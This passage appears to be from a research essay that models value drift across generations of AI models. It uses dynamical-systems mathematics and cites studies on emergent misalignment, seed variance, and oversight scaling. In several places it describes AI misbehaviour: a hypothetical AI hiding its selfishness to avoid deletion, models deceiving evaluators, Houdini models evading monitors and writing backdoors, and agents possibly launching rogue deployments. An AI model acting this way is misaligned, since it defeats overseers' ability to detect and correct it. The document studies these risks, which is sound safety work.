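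Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025) proved in *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations* that when damping varies, the expected time before a line of models leaves the basin grows only as a power of the basin's width, with Kesten's κ as the exponent. If the damping factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, doubling the basin's width keeps the line inside for only about twice as long. Making the damping more consistent could therefore improve safety more than widening the basin.

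### How much training runs differ

Developers can estimate σ by repeating a handover and changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained two small models on harmless instructions, with five seeds per recipe, and sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A range of 9 percentage points among five runs suggests a σ of about 4 points, part of which comes from randomness in the answers rather than in the training. If k were 0.9, this σ would leave a lasting spread of about 9 points.

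Larger models also vary between runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, which also made it behave badly in unrelated situations. Five runs had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Four more runs started from a version first trained on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, which were meant to prevent the wider misbehaviour. All four scored worse, between 0.37 and 0.55.

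Random variation can also determine whether a problem appears at all. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. A developer who trained one of those three models only once would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

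Other results range from very stable to almost useless. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared two ways of labelling safety data and found a 5.1-point difference in refusals, with a standard deviation of only 0.34 points over five seeds. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), response-style training increased stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points with three seeds. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one measure of faithful reasoning was +0.05, −0.07 and +0.11 in three runs with the same objective, so even its sign depended on chance.

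The error bars that researchers usually report show how much a score would change with different test questions, not with a different training run. For one test of ability, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar of 3.4 points. Repeating runs is expensive, so many studies don't do it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, covers 104 combinations of model and training data with one seed each.

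### Errors that all runs share

Varying the seed reveals only the errors that differ between runs. In Fraser and colleagues' experiment, every training run on human-written answers produced a model more harmful than the original. The average increase is a constant shift, and only the variation around it is noise. When they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the harm was much smaller, so the shift came mainly from the content of the data, which was the same for every seed.

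Averaging reduces only the noise. A developer who trained ten candidates and combined them perfectly would cut σ to about a third of its original value and leave the push unchanged.

Using several AI judges to grade a successor has the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, and an average of 0.24 between different models. With a correlation of 0.375, averaging any number of equally accurate judges still leaves at least 61% of a single judge's typical error. Using different models helps more, but they also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

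An error that all runs of one recipe share is a constant push only if later recipes repeat it. A bias toward flattery in human ratings might persist for many generations, but a badly chosen dataset might affect just one. If each generation has new one-generation mistakes, in no particular direction, they act as noise over the whole line, even though every seed within a generation shows the same error. Experiments that vary only the seed would miss this noise, so the σ they measure is probably too low for a real line of models, where the recipe changes every generation.

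## Directions in which deviations shrink or grow

A model's values can deviate in many ways at once, and a handover may correct some deviations and worsen others. The Jacobian J, the table of slopes that determined the settled spread, also shows which combinations of deviations shrink and which grow.

### Two linked values

Take two values, honesty and deference to users. Let h be how much less honest a model is than people intended, and u how much more it defers to its users. Suppose that the fixed point lies exactly at the intended values, where both are zero. A handover passes on 80% of each deviation and also turns 30% of each into the other. An overly deferential model writes answers that tell users what they want to hear, and a successor trained on them becomes less honest. An evasive model's answers, in turn, teach its successor to put pleasing people first. The rule is

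h(n+1) = 0.8·h(n) + 0.3·u(n)

u(n+1) = 0.3·h(n) + 0.8·u(n)

and its four numbers are the Jacobian. If an experimenter made two teachers that differed only in honesty, and tested their students only for honesty, the slope would be 0.8. The same experiment on deference would also give 0.8, so both values would seem to contract. But a model that is off by 1 in both values has a successor that is off by 1.1 in both. A model with h = 1 and u = −1, which is evasive but defers too little, has a successor at 0.5 and −0.5, because here the two leaks work against the inherited deviations.

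In these two directions a handover changes the size of the deviation but not its proportions. Mathematicians call such a direction an eigenvector of J, and the factor its eigenvalue. With two values, the eigenvalues λ solve

λ² − (0.8 + 0.8)λ + (0.8·0.8 − 0.3·0.3) = 0

which gives 1.1 and 0.5. Every other deviation is a mixture of the two directions, and each part changes by its own factor. Some tables have complex eigenvalues, in which case the deviation circles the fixed point as it shrinks or grows.

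A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, and unstable if any is larger. If the largest is exactly 1 in size, the slopes alone don't determine whether the point is stable. A point with some eigenvalues smaller than 1 in size and at least one larger is called a saddle, named after the riding saddle, where a marble rolls towards the middle from the front or back but falls off at the sides.

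### Early success near a saddle

Suppose a line starts with a deviation of 1 in the shrinking direction and 0.001 in the growing one. After n handovers, the two parts are 0.5ⁿ and 0.001·1.1ⁿ, and the total deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Generation | Shrinking part | Growing part | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | 1.0000 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0016 | 0.0313 |
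| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 0.0028 |
| 20 | 0.0000 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 40 | 0.0000 | 0.0453 | 0.0453 |
| 60 | 0.0000 | 0.3045 | 0.3045 |
| 73 | 0.0000 | 1.0512 | 1.0512 |

The total deviation falls for ten generations, to less than a three-hundredth of its initial size, then grows and exceeds its initial size at generation 73. Hardt's method, applied to the first three generations, gives a contraction factor of 0.5 and no sign of the later growth. If the developers' tests can't detect deviations below 0.01, the line appears to have no deviation from generation 7 to generation 24.

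A long run of improvement shows that the largest deviations were in shrinking directions, but it doesn't show that the process is stable. Reducing the initial deviation in a growing direction helps little. With a growth factor of 1.1 per generation, a deviation that starts ten times smaller reaches any given size only 24 generations later. Random errors of 0.01 per handover in that direction would bring the deviation to 1 after about 40 generations, even if it started at zero. With a growth factor of 2, the original deviation would reach 1 in only ten handovers.

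Developers would learn more from the make-up of the deviation than from its size. In this example, the errors in honesty and deference start with opposite signs but have the same sign from generation 9, because the growing part of the deviation is then larger than the shrinking part. Creating deviations on purpose is quicker than waiting for this change, by which time the errors may be too small to measure. With one pair of teachers that differ in honesty and another that differ in deference, an experimenter can measure all four slopes by testing every student for both values. This method needs one pair per value, so 500 values would require 500 pairs.

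### Growth before decay

Eigenvalues below 1 guarantee only that small deviations die out eventually. They can grow a great deal first, as they do under this rule:

h(n+1) = 0.9·h(n) + 5·u(n)

u(n+1) = 0.9·u(n)

Here deference strongly affects honesty, but honesty has no effect on deference. The Jacobian has the rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), and its only eigenvalue is 0.9. A line that starts with h = 0 and u = 1 reaches

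h(n) = 5n·0.9ⁿ⁻¹

which is 5 after one handover, 9 after two and 12.2 after three. It peaks at about 19 after nine or ten, and the total deviation doesn't fall below 1 again until generation 55. Each generation inherits most of its predecessor's dishonesty and receives a fresh instalment from the excess deference, which fades only slowly.

The slopes describe the rule only near the fixed point, so this growth may never reverse. Suppose the basin ends at h = 10 and the rule is nearly linear up to there. The line then leaves the basin at the third handover, and any line that starts with u above about 0.52 eventually leaves, even though the fixed point is stable and the starting model was perfectly honest. Under a metric that gave honesty a thirtieth of the weight, the measured deviation would shrink steadily, but the edge of the basin would not move.

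Repeated errors cause larger deviations than a single error. A constant push of 0.01 on deference leads to long-run deviations of 0.1 in deference and 5 in honesty. If the errors in deference are random with standard deviation σ, the long-run standard deviation of honesty is about 81σ, compared with 2.3σ for a value with the same eigenvalue but no such link. In both cases, developers who tracked only deference would think it was well controlled.

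### Many weakly linked values

In 1972 Robert May asked whether a large ecosystem would be stable if its species affected one another at random. In his model, each of n populations would return to its usual level at a rate of 1 if the others had no effect on it. A fraction C of the possible interactions between species exist, and their strengths are random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When n is large, the system is almost certainly stable if σ√(nC) is below 1 and almost certainly unstable if it is above 1. Adding species or links therefore tends to destabilise the system.

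The result carries over to maps. Suppose that each of n values passes on a share c of its own deviation, and that random links connect it to the others. The eigenvalues then fill a disc of radius σ√(nC) around c, so the condition for stability becomes

c + σ√(nC) < 1

With c = 0.8, each value would lose a fifth of its own deviation at every handover. If 500 values all affect one another, the fixed point is stable only when σ is below 0.009, so typical leaks of 1% between values would make it unstable. If each value affected only a tenth of the others, the limit would be 0.028.

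Training doesn't link values at random. Honesty about money and honesty about medicine probably rise and fall together, whereas a taste for brevity may have little to do with either. This structure can make deviations grow as well as shrink. Suppose that each of the 500 values passes 0.1% of its deviation to every other, always with the same sign. If links of that size were random, the largest eigenvalue would be about 0.82. With equal links it is 0.8 + 499·0.001, or about 1.3, so deviations grow in the direction in which all the values get worse together. The other 499 eigenvalues are 0.799. Links that cancelled one another would be harmless, so the danger depends on whether real training moves many values in the same direction.

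### Behaviours that shift together

There is good evidence that changing one value sometimes changes others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this effect with repeated runs on insecure code. When a change in one value moves many others in this way, the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are far from zero.

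*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing the damaged model's activations along a direction that corresponds to honesty in the original model raised the honesty score to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, and lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% or 20.8%. The honesty direction evidently still worked after the damaging training. But pushing the model past its original honesty removed at most half of the misaligned answers, so the damage was not all in that one direction.

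Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found an effect that was broad but uneven across questions. They compared activations before and after narrow training and found a moderate to high overlap between the shifts on the training prompts and those on the test prompts. Part of the unevenness seems to come from the original model, since its activations before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would do on particular questions afterwards. They also tried other learning schedules on the same data, to see whether the model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, and found no strong examples.

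Such shifts are often easy to detect in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow training creates strong biases in these activations, and that simple tools can use the biases to identify what the training was about. Passing values from one flagship model to the next involves far more varied training data, so the traces may be much harder to read.

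Persona vectors are a way to name these directions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a personality trait can correspond to a direction in a model's activations, and that this direction can be extracted automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The method takes the average activations for responses that show more of the trait and subtracts the average for responses that show less. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along the vector. Researchers have also combined several vectors, using two for each of the five standard dimensions of human personality.

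If ten such directions captured most of what changes at a handover, an experimenter could estimate their Jacobian with ten pairs of teachers instead of 500. However, a convenient direction inside one network need not be an eigenvector of a handover. To test this, an experimenter would have to shift a teacher along the direction, train a student and check that the student had shifted the same way. A student built on a new base model would also need its own vectors, and matching them to the teacher's would add another source of error. Deviations might also grow fastest in a direction that nobody thought to describe.

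### What makes a trait more common during training

A handover often includes reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Researchers have recently begun to measure which traits this strengthens and why. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training pipelines and models. They want to express the mostly qualitative arguments about these pressures in common terms, and to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can treat the cause.

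Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, approached the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. Let s be the amount of the trait in a response, and T its average over all the responses that a model might give. Let ω be the probability of a response after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

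ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The first term, the covariance, is positive if the responses that gain probability have more of the trait than average. The second term measures how much the score of the same response changes. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, such as flattery, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose that 20% of answers are flattering, and that a training step makes these 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 1.2·0.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24%.

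A trait can grow even if nobody rewards it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model was right. When the suggestions were correct at most 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, the model did not learn to follow them. When they were correct 50% of the time, one of three training runs followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did at each level. The summed covariances matched the measured change to within 0.016 on average. Runs in the same condition differed only in their seed, so small early differences seem to have grown, as they would in an unstable direction, although three runs per condition are few.

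A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of another Qwen model through 20 training steps on word problems. Features associated with high reward at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with low reward became weaker. The equation predicted the individual changes with a correlation of 0.98.

These terms give at best one ingredient of a handover's slope along a given direction, because a handover consists of many training steps and the next handover may start again from a new base model. In the flattery example, dividing the change of 0.04 by the share of 0.20 gives growth of 20% per step, or a factor of 1.2. That factor would be an eigenvalue at the point where flattery is absent if it stayed at 1.2 whenever flattery was rare, but it doesn't stay constant. The internal features stopped changing after three to five steps, while the model's answers continued to improve.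 The covariance also combines every reason for a trait's rise, including its association with other traits, whereas the Jacobian keeps those links separate. And ω is known only after the training step, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting, not forecasting.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at real forecasts. Its formula says that a behaviour found in a fraction π of responses gains log-weight in each batch of training by

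Δθ = κη·π·Ā

where Ā is how much better than average those responses score, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. Together, π and Ā predicted the effects of reinforcement learning better than π alone, and the report compares predicted and actual gains for 318 training runs. The developers used the predictions to design filters and reward changes against habits such as unnecessary formatting.

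Because of the factor π, a rare behaviour spreads more slowly at first than in the steady growth of the saddle, and more suddenly later. If log-weight means log-odds and κη·Ā stays at 0.1, a behaviour that starts in 1% of responses takes about 1,000 batches to reach half of them, and the first 500 only bring it to 2%. One that starts at 10% reaches half in about 100 batches. At π = 0 the slope is exactly 1 whatever the reward, so an eigenvalue measured where the behaviour is absent would not show whether it will spread.

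Reward can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs, as Soubki and colleagues also point out. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the same limit for motivations, since the reward can only be applied to those that a model happens to try out during training. Good traits that are missing at the start may therefore stay missing, however well the developers design the reward.

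### Thick and thin directions of a basin

An eigenvalue gives the speed of return near a fixed point, but not the size of the basin, which is the set of starting points that return to it. The rule x/2 + x³/2 has a slope of 0.5 at zero and a basin from −1 to 1. The rule x/2 + x³/200 has the same slope, but its basin runs from −10 to 10. If one value follows the first rule and another the second, a model with deviations of 0.5 and 5 will recover, but a model with deviations of 1.1 and 0 will not, even though the second model starts much closer to the fixed point. A saddle is the extreme case because its basin has no thickness in the growing direction.

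The commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* who described the basin as thick in some dimensions and thin in others suggested that it is harder to be mistaken about broad principles of learning and reasoning than about particular moral questions. A system that looked for its own mistakes by roughly human standards might therefore remove errors faster than it introduced them, even if many of its specific values were wrong at first. On this account, the basin is thin for the principles, which must start nearly right, and thick for specific values, which can start much further off.

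Dai replied by asking how likely humanity was to be careful enough when, by a generous estimate, three people were working full time on the relevant philosophical questions. Without more of that work, Dai thought, people would have to be lucky enough that the basin was thick in every dimension. Developers can at least use the commenter's picture to decide where to focus their effort. But it depends on the assumption that good principles correct bad values more strongly than bad values corrupt the principles, and nobody has measured the two Jacobian entries that represent these effects.

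A critic of the argument for a basin imagined an AI that is partly aligned and partly selfish, and that expects people to delete it if they find out. Such an AI might hide and entrench its selfishness, which would also put this deviation beyond correction. Dearnaley answered that an AI which cares mostly about its creators' interests would see a slight self-interest as a flaw and accept its removal, but agreed that a more selfish one might not be persuaded. Dearnaley therefore placed a saddle point between creator-interested and self-interested AI, as part of the basin's border. Models near it could move into the basin or away from it, slowly at first.

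Dearnaley also doubted that an AI far from selfishness would be drawn toward it. Evolution makes organisms selfish by selecting among random variations, and AI systems don't reproduce and compete in that way. But reinforcement learning selects among a model's responses, and the Price equation describes both kinds of selection, which weakens this reply. If models that avoid interruption finish more tasks, and the reward depends on finishing tasks, avoiding interruption can become more common even if no model has the goal of becoming more selfish. The saddle would then lie closer to the intended values than we would expect from the AI's own reasoning alone.

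## Loss of stability as human oversight weakens

The Jacobian describes how a handover affects deviations while conditions stay the same. However, people may check each generation of AI less thoroughly than the last, because models do more of the work, do it faster or do it in ways that are hard to follow. A fixed point that was stable under close oversight can then become unstable or disappear, a change called a bifurcation.

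### A model with adjustable oversight

Let r be the rate at which deviations grow if nobody corrects them, and let h now stand for the strength of human oversight instead of honesty. A simple rule that combines them is

x(n+1) = (1 + r)·x(n) − h·x(n)/(1 + x(n)²)

Oversight removes a share h of a small deviation, but only half that share at x = 1 and a tenth of it at x = 3. This weakening is an assumption. One reason for it is that a model far from the intended values may hide that fact, or give bad advice to the people who rely on it to review its successor. Another reason, which Pu and colleagues point out, is that an AI system that can revise the process that improves it may also change the procedures for auditing and undoing those revisions.

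The intended values, x = 0, are always a fixed point. The slope there is 1 + r − h, so the point is stable when h lies between r and 2 + r. Growth and correction also balance where h/(1 + x²) = r, which gives two more fixed points:

x = ±√(h/r − 1)

Both are unstable. Correction outweighs growth between them and growth outweighs correction outside, so they mark the edges of the basin. With r = 0.1:

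| Oversight h | Recovery factor (slope at 0) | Basin | Handovers to remove 90% of a small deviation | Largest constant push the line can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −2 to 2 | 5 | 0.165 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −1 to 1 | 22 | 0.030 |
| 0.11 | 0.99 | −0.32 to 0.32 | 230 | 0.001 |

The basin shrinks well before stability is lost. At h = 0.11 small deviations still die out, so a test that introduced a deviation of 0.1 would show the line recovering, but a deviation of 0.4 would now grow. With random errors of 0.05 per handover, the long-run spread of deviations at h = 0.11 would be wider than the basin, and random errors would push the line out of it before h fell to 0.1.

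The last column matters because most handovers probably have some constant push. A push moves the stable point away from zero and brings one edge of the basin towards it. If the push is too strong, the stable point and that edge meet and vanish (a fold bifurcation). From the first row to the last, the basin becomes about six times narrower, while the tolerable push becomes 140 times smaller. With a push of 0.03, an oversight strength of 0.2 is just enough, and at 0.19 there is no fixed point near the intended values. The line then needs almost twice as much oversight as it would at the threshold h = r.

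### When restoring oversight is not enough

Suppose a line of AI generations has a deviation x of 0.5, which an oversight strength h of 0.2 would eventually correct. If oversight then stops for a while, reversing the drift afterwards requires h to exceed r(1 + x²), where x is the deviation when oversight resumes.

| Handovers without oversight | Deviation | Oversight needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
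| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 3.36 | 1.23 |
| 24 | 4.92 | 2.53 |

After four handovers with weakened oversight, restoring it to its old strength of 0.2 is enough. After eight, that strength fails, although it would have kept the line safe indefinitely if nobody had relaxed it. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. After 24 handovers, the necessary strength is above 2.1, the highest value at which x = 0 is stable, so people would have to apply it and then reduce it as the deviation shrank.

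When the deviation grows slowly, however, there is time to restore oversight. If h falls from 0.2 to 0.05 when the deviation is 0.1, the line takes about 40 handovers to reach the edge of the old basin, and restoring h to 0.2 at any point before then makes the deviation shrink again.

The shape of the correction determines whether hysteresis occurs at all. If large deviations alarm people and make them correct a greater share, a suitable rule for moderate deviations is

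x(n+1) = (1 + r)·x(n) − h·x(n)·(1 + x(n)²)

The intended values still lose their stability when h falls below r, but the line now moves to a new stable point nearby. At h = 0.09 that point is at 0.33, and raising h back to 0.2 returns the line to zero. Both cases are pitchfork bifurcations, subcritical when the loss is abrupt and hard to reverse and supercritical when it is gradual. The supercritical case describes AI better if badly misaligned models are easier to notice, and the subcritical case does if they are better at avoiding correction. Both seem possible, since a model that is rude to users would prompt a quick response, whereas one that deceives its evaluators might not.

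Unlike the managers of a polluted lake, AI developers can also go back to a saved generation, which resets x at once and avoids the hysteresis. Doing so loses any progress made since, and it works only if someone notices the problem and the deviation has not already spread into shared code, test sets or archives of training data. Pu and colleagues' example of an inherited instruction to skip a security check, which survived a return to clean tests, illustrates the second condition. They also cite a survey that found little evidence of repair across successor systems.

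### Instability from too much or too late correction

Oversight can also be too strong. When h exceeds 2 + r, the slope at zero falls below −1, and successive models land on alternate sides of the intended values. This is a flip bifurcation. At r = 0.1 and h = 2.3, the line eventually alternates permanently between 0.31 and −0.31. For example, a company might make one model too willing to help with dangerous requests, overcorrect so that the next refuses harmless ones, and then overcorrect again. In this mathematical model, overcorrection is a milder fault than neglect because the swings start small and disappear when h falls below 2.1.

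Delayed correction produces slower cycles. If developers respond to the deviation from two generations ago, the upper limit on h falls from 2.1 to 0.59, and just beyond that limit the deviation oscillates with a period of about 11 generations. At the limit, the modulus of a pair of complex eigenvalues passes 1, which is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. At two releases a year, a full cycle would take more than five years, and the first half would look like steady drift.

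### Whether there would be a warning

Recovery slows as the threshold approaches, which suggests that developers could detect the danger in advance. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed early-warning signals of this kind for ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. A system close to some kinds of tipping point returns more slowly from small disturbances, so its state varies more and each measurement is more like the previous one. In the oversight model, the lasting spread rises from 1.25 times the random error per handover at h = 0.5 to 2.3 times at h = 0.2 and 7.1 times at h = 0.11.

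Critics have found both missed transitions and false alarms. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in 2010 that some ecological models shift abruptly without any of the usual warning signals. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Hastings warned against testing the signals only on systems known to have collapsed. Some of those systems collapsed by chance, without losing stability beforehand, and the chance fluctuations that led to collapse can look like a warning.

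Both problems would affect a line of AI models. A new training method that doubled the random error would double the spread, even if oversight had not changed. A company that replaced human reviewers in a single release could take h from 0.5 to below 0.1, with no gradual approach to notice. And if models hide their deviations better with each generation, the measured spread may stay flat while the true spread grows.

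The shortage of data is probably the greatest obstacle. If h starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.05 per handover, it reaches the threshold after only eight handovers. At a recovery factor of 0.9, generations are so similar that ten of them provide about as much information about the spread as one independent measurement. Short records also make the usual estimate of the correlation between successive generations too low. With ten generations and a true correlation of 0.9, the estimate would average roughly 0.5, which would make the system look far from the threshold.

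Experiments could supply what the release record can't. Developers would need to measure:

- the recovery factor, by planting a small deviation in one of two otherwise identical models and comparing their successors;
- the grip of oversight on large deviations, by repeating this with bigger ones;
- the growth rate r, by running the same handovers without correction;
- the random error, by repeating a handover with different seeds and different recipes.

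All of these need a test that measures the same thing in every generation. With small models, researchers could afford to run many lines at different levels of oversight and see at what level they lose stability. Vo and colleagues' ten-handover lines show that such experiments are feasible, though those lines had no human oversight to vary. The threshold may be different for a flagship model.

### How much of the research AI leads

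Stability in the model depends on the ratio of h to r. Oversight can therefore become inadequate without declining if deviations grow faster, or if people do the same amount of checking when there is much more work to check.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three indicators: how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the concern behind the first indicator, which is that AI may move from collaborating with people to leading the work and making consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development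 in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) covers this estimate in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

If oversight weakened in proportion to this share, a line that started at h = 0.2 would now be at 0.148. Its basin would have shrunk from 1 to 0.69, and it would lose stability once AI led half of the work. But the proportionality is only a guess, because Claude did this work under human supervision, and people may carefully check a project even if they did not choose its direction. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which belong to the line whose role is being measured.

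In Anthropic's account of AI building itself, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the productivity gain, but the volume still matters for oversight. If the hours of human review had stayed the same, each line would have received an eighth of the attention. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

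When releases come faster, more generations pass before a fault is discovered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI itself (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Suppose a fault takes six months to discover and releases speed up from one every six months to one every three. The delay grows from one generation to two, and the upper limit on h falls from 1.0 to 0.59, even though the evaluators work as fast as before.

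Companies have set their own thresholds for such changes. Anthropic's policy defines one for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So it can be hard to tell when even a predefined threshold has been crossed,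 and this one is based on speed, which is easier to observe than the strength of oversight.

### How oversight scales with the capability gap

Overseers may also fail because the model they check is more capable than they are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade oversight. They gave each language model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it gives the Guard's chance of winning as

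p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give 50%, and a deficit of 400 points gives 9%. Engels and colleagues then examined how these ratings depend on a model's general ability, for which they used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

| Game | Guard's task | How ratings change with general ability | Success at a gap of 400 points in general ability |
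|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side of an argument | Only the Guard's rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer finds a deliberate flaw in a program | Both rise, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | Only the Guard's rises | 9.4% |

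A judge who guessed would be right half the time in debate, so debate may not be the exception it appears to be. The success rates fall further as the gap widens.

These percentages assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check must succeed. Suppose both players' ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and the target is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in the game. A single check succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two checks succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With two intermediate models, all three checks succeed 16% of the time.

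To apply a success rate to the oversight model, suppose that small deviations grow by 10% per handover and that successful oversight removes half of the inherited deviation. The deviation is then multiplied by 0.6 after a success and by 1.1 after a failure. Under the logarithmic condition for random damping, it dies out in the long run only if oversight succeeds in more than about 16% of handovers. The success rates for Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames are all below that threshold at a gap of 400 points.

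Engels and colleagues consider a harsher case, in which a single failure means permanent loss of control, so no restoring force can correct it. If each handover has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about seven handovers. If the chance of failure is 1%, this takes 69 handovers.

The games are a severe test because the researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, whereas most deviations in a line of models would not be deliberate. The AI in Wargames only described how it would escape. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder for the Guard to detect. Real handovers could still be worse than the games, because errors at one step may carry over into the next, whereas the calculation treats the steps as independent.

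The slopes are more encouraging than the percentages, because in three of the four games general ability helped the overseer more than the model trying to evade it. If both improved together, with the gap between them fixed, oversight in those games would get easier. But the gap has to stay small, and a human overseer doesn't improve with each model release.

Later work has moved closer to real conditions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which one model reviewed another's actions and had to flag any agent secretly pursuing a second task. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models, and METR also measured the effect of letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning. Between March and June 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies monitored them. METR's *Progress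 Report* (2026) concludes that agents in use inside these companies might well have been able to set up a small "rogue deployment", operating on their own without anyone knowing, and might have had a reason to try. AISI's finding that its monitors are losing some of the properties they depend on also suggests that the gap is widening in practice.

### What could strengthen oversight

Companies can respond by bringing in outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, and says they should hold no shares in the company. Six METR staff now work in its offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.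 It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

This is a change from earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the report itself to go on, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. The deeper access has come with more secrecy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions had affected them.

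Embedded assessors mainly improve observability. They raise h only if the company acts on their findings, and six people can't review every change to a successor. Their greatest value may be continuity. Assessors who stayed for several generations could apply the same tests to each model and would have less reason than the developers to explain away a bad trend.

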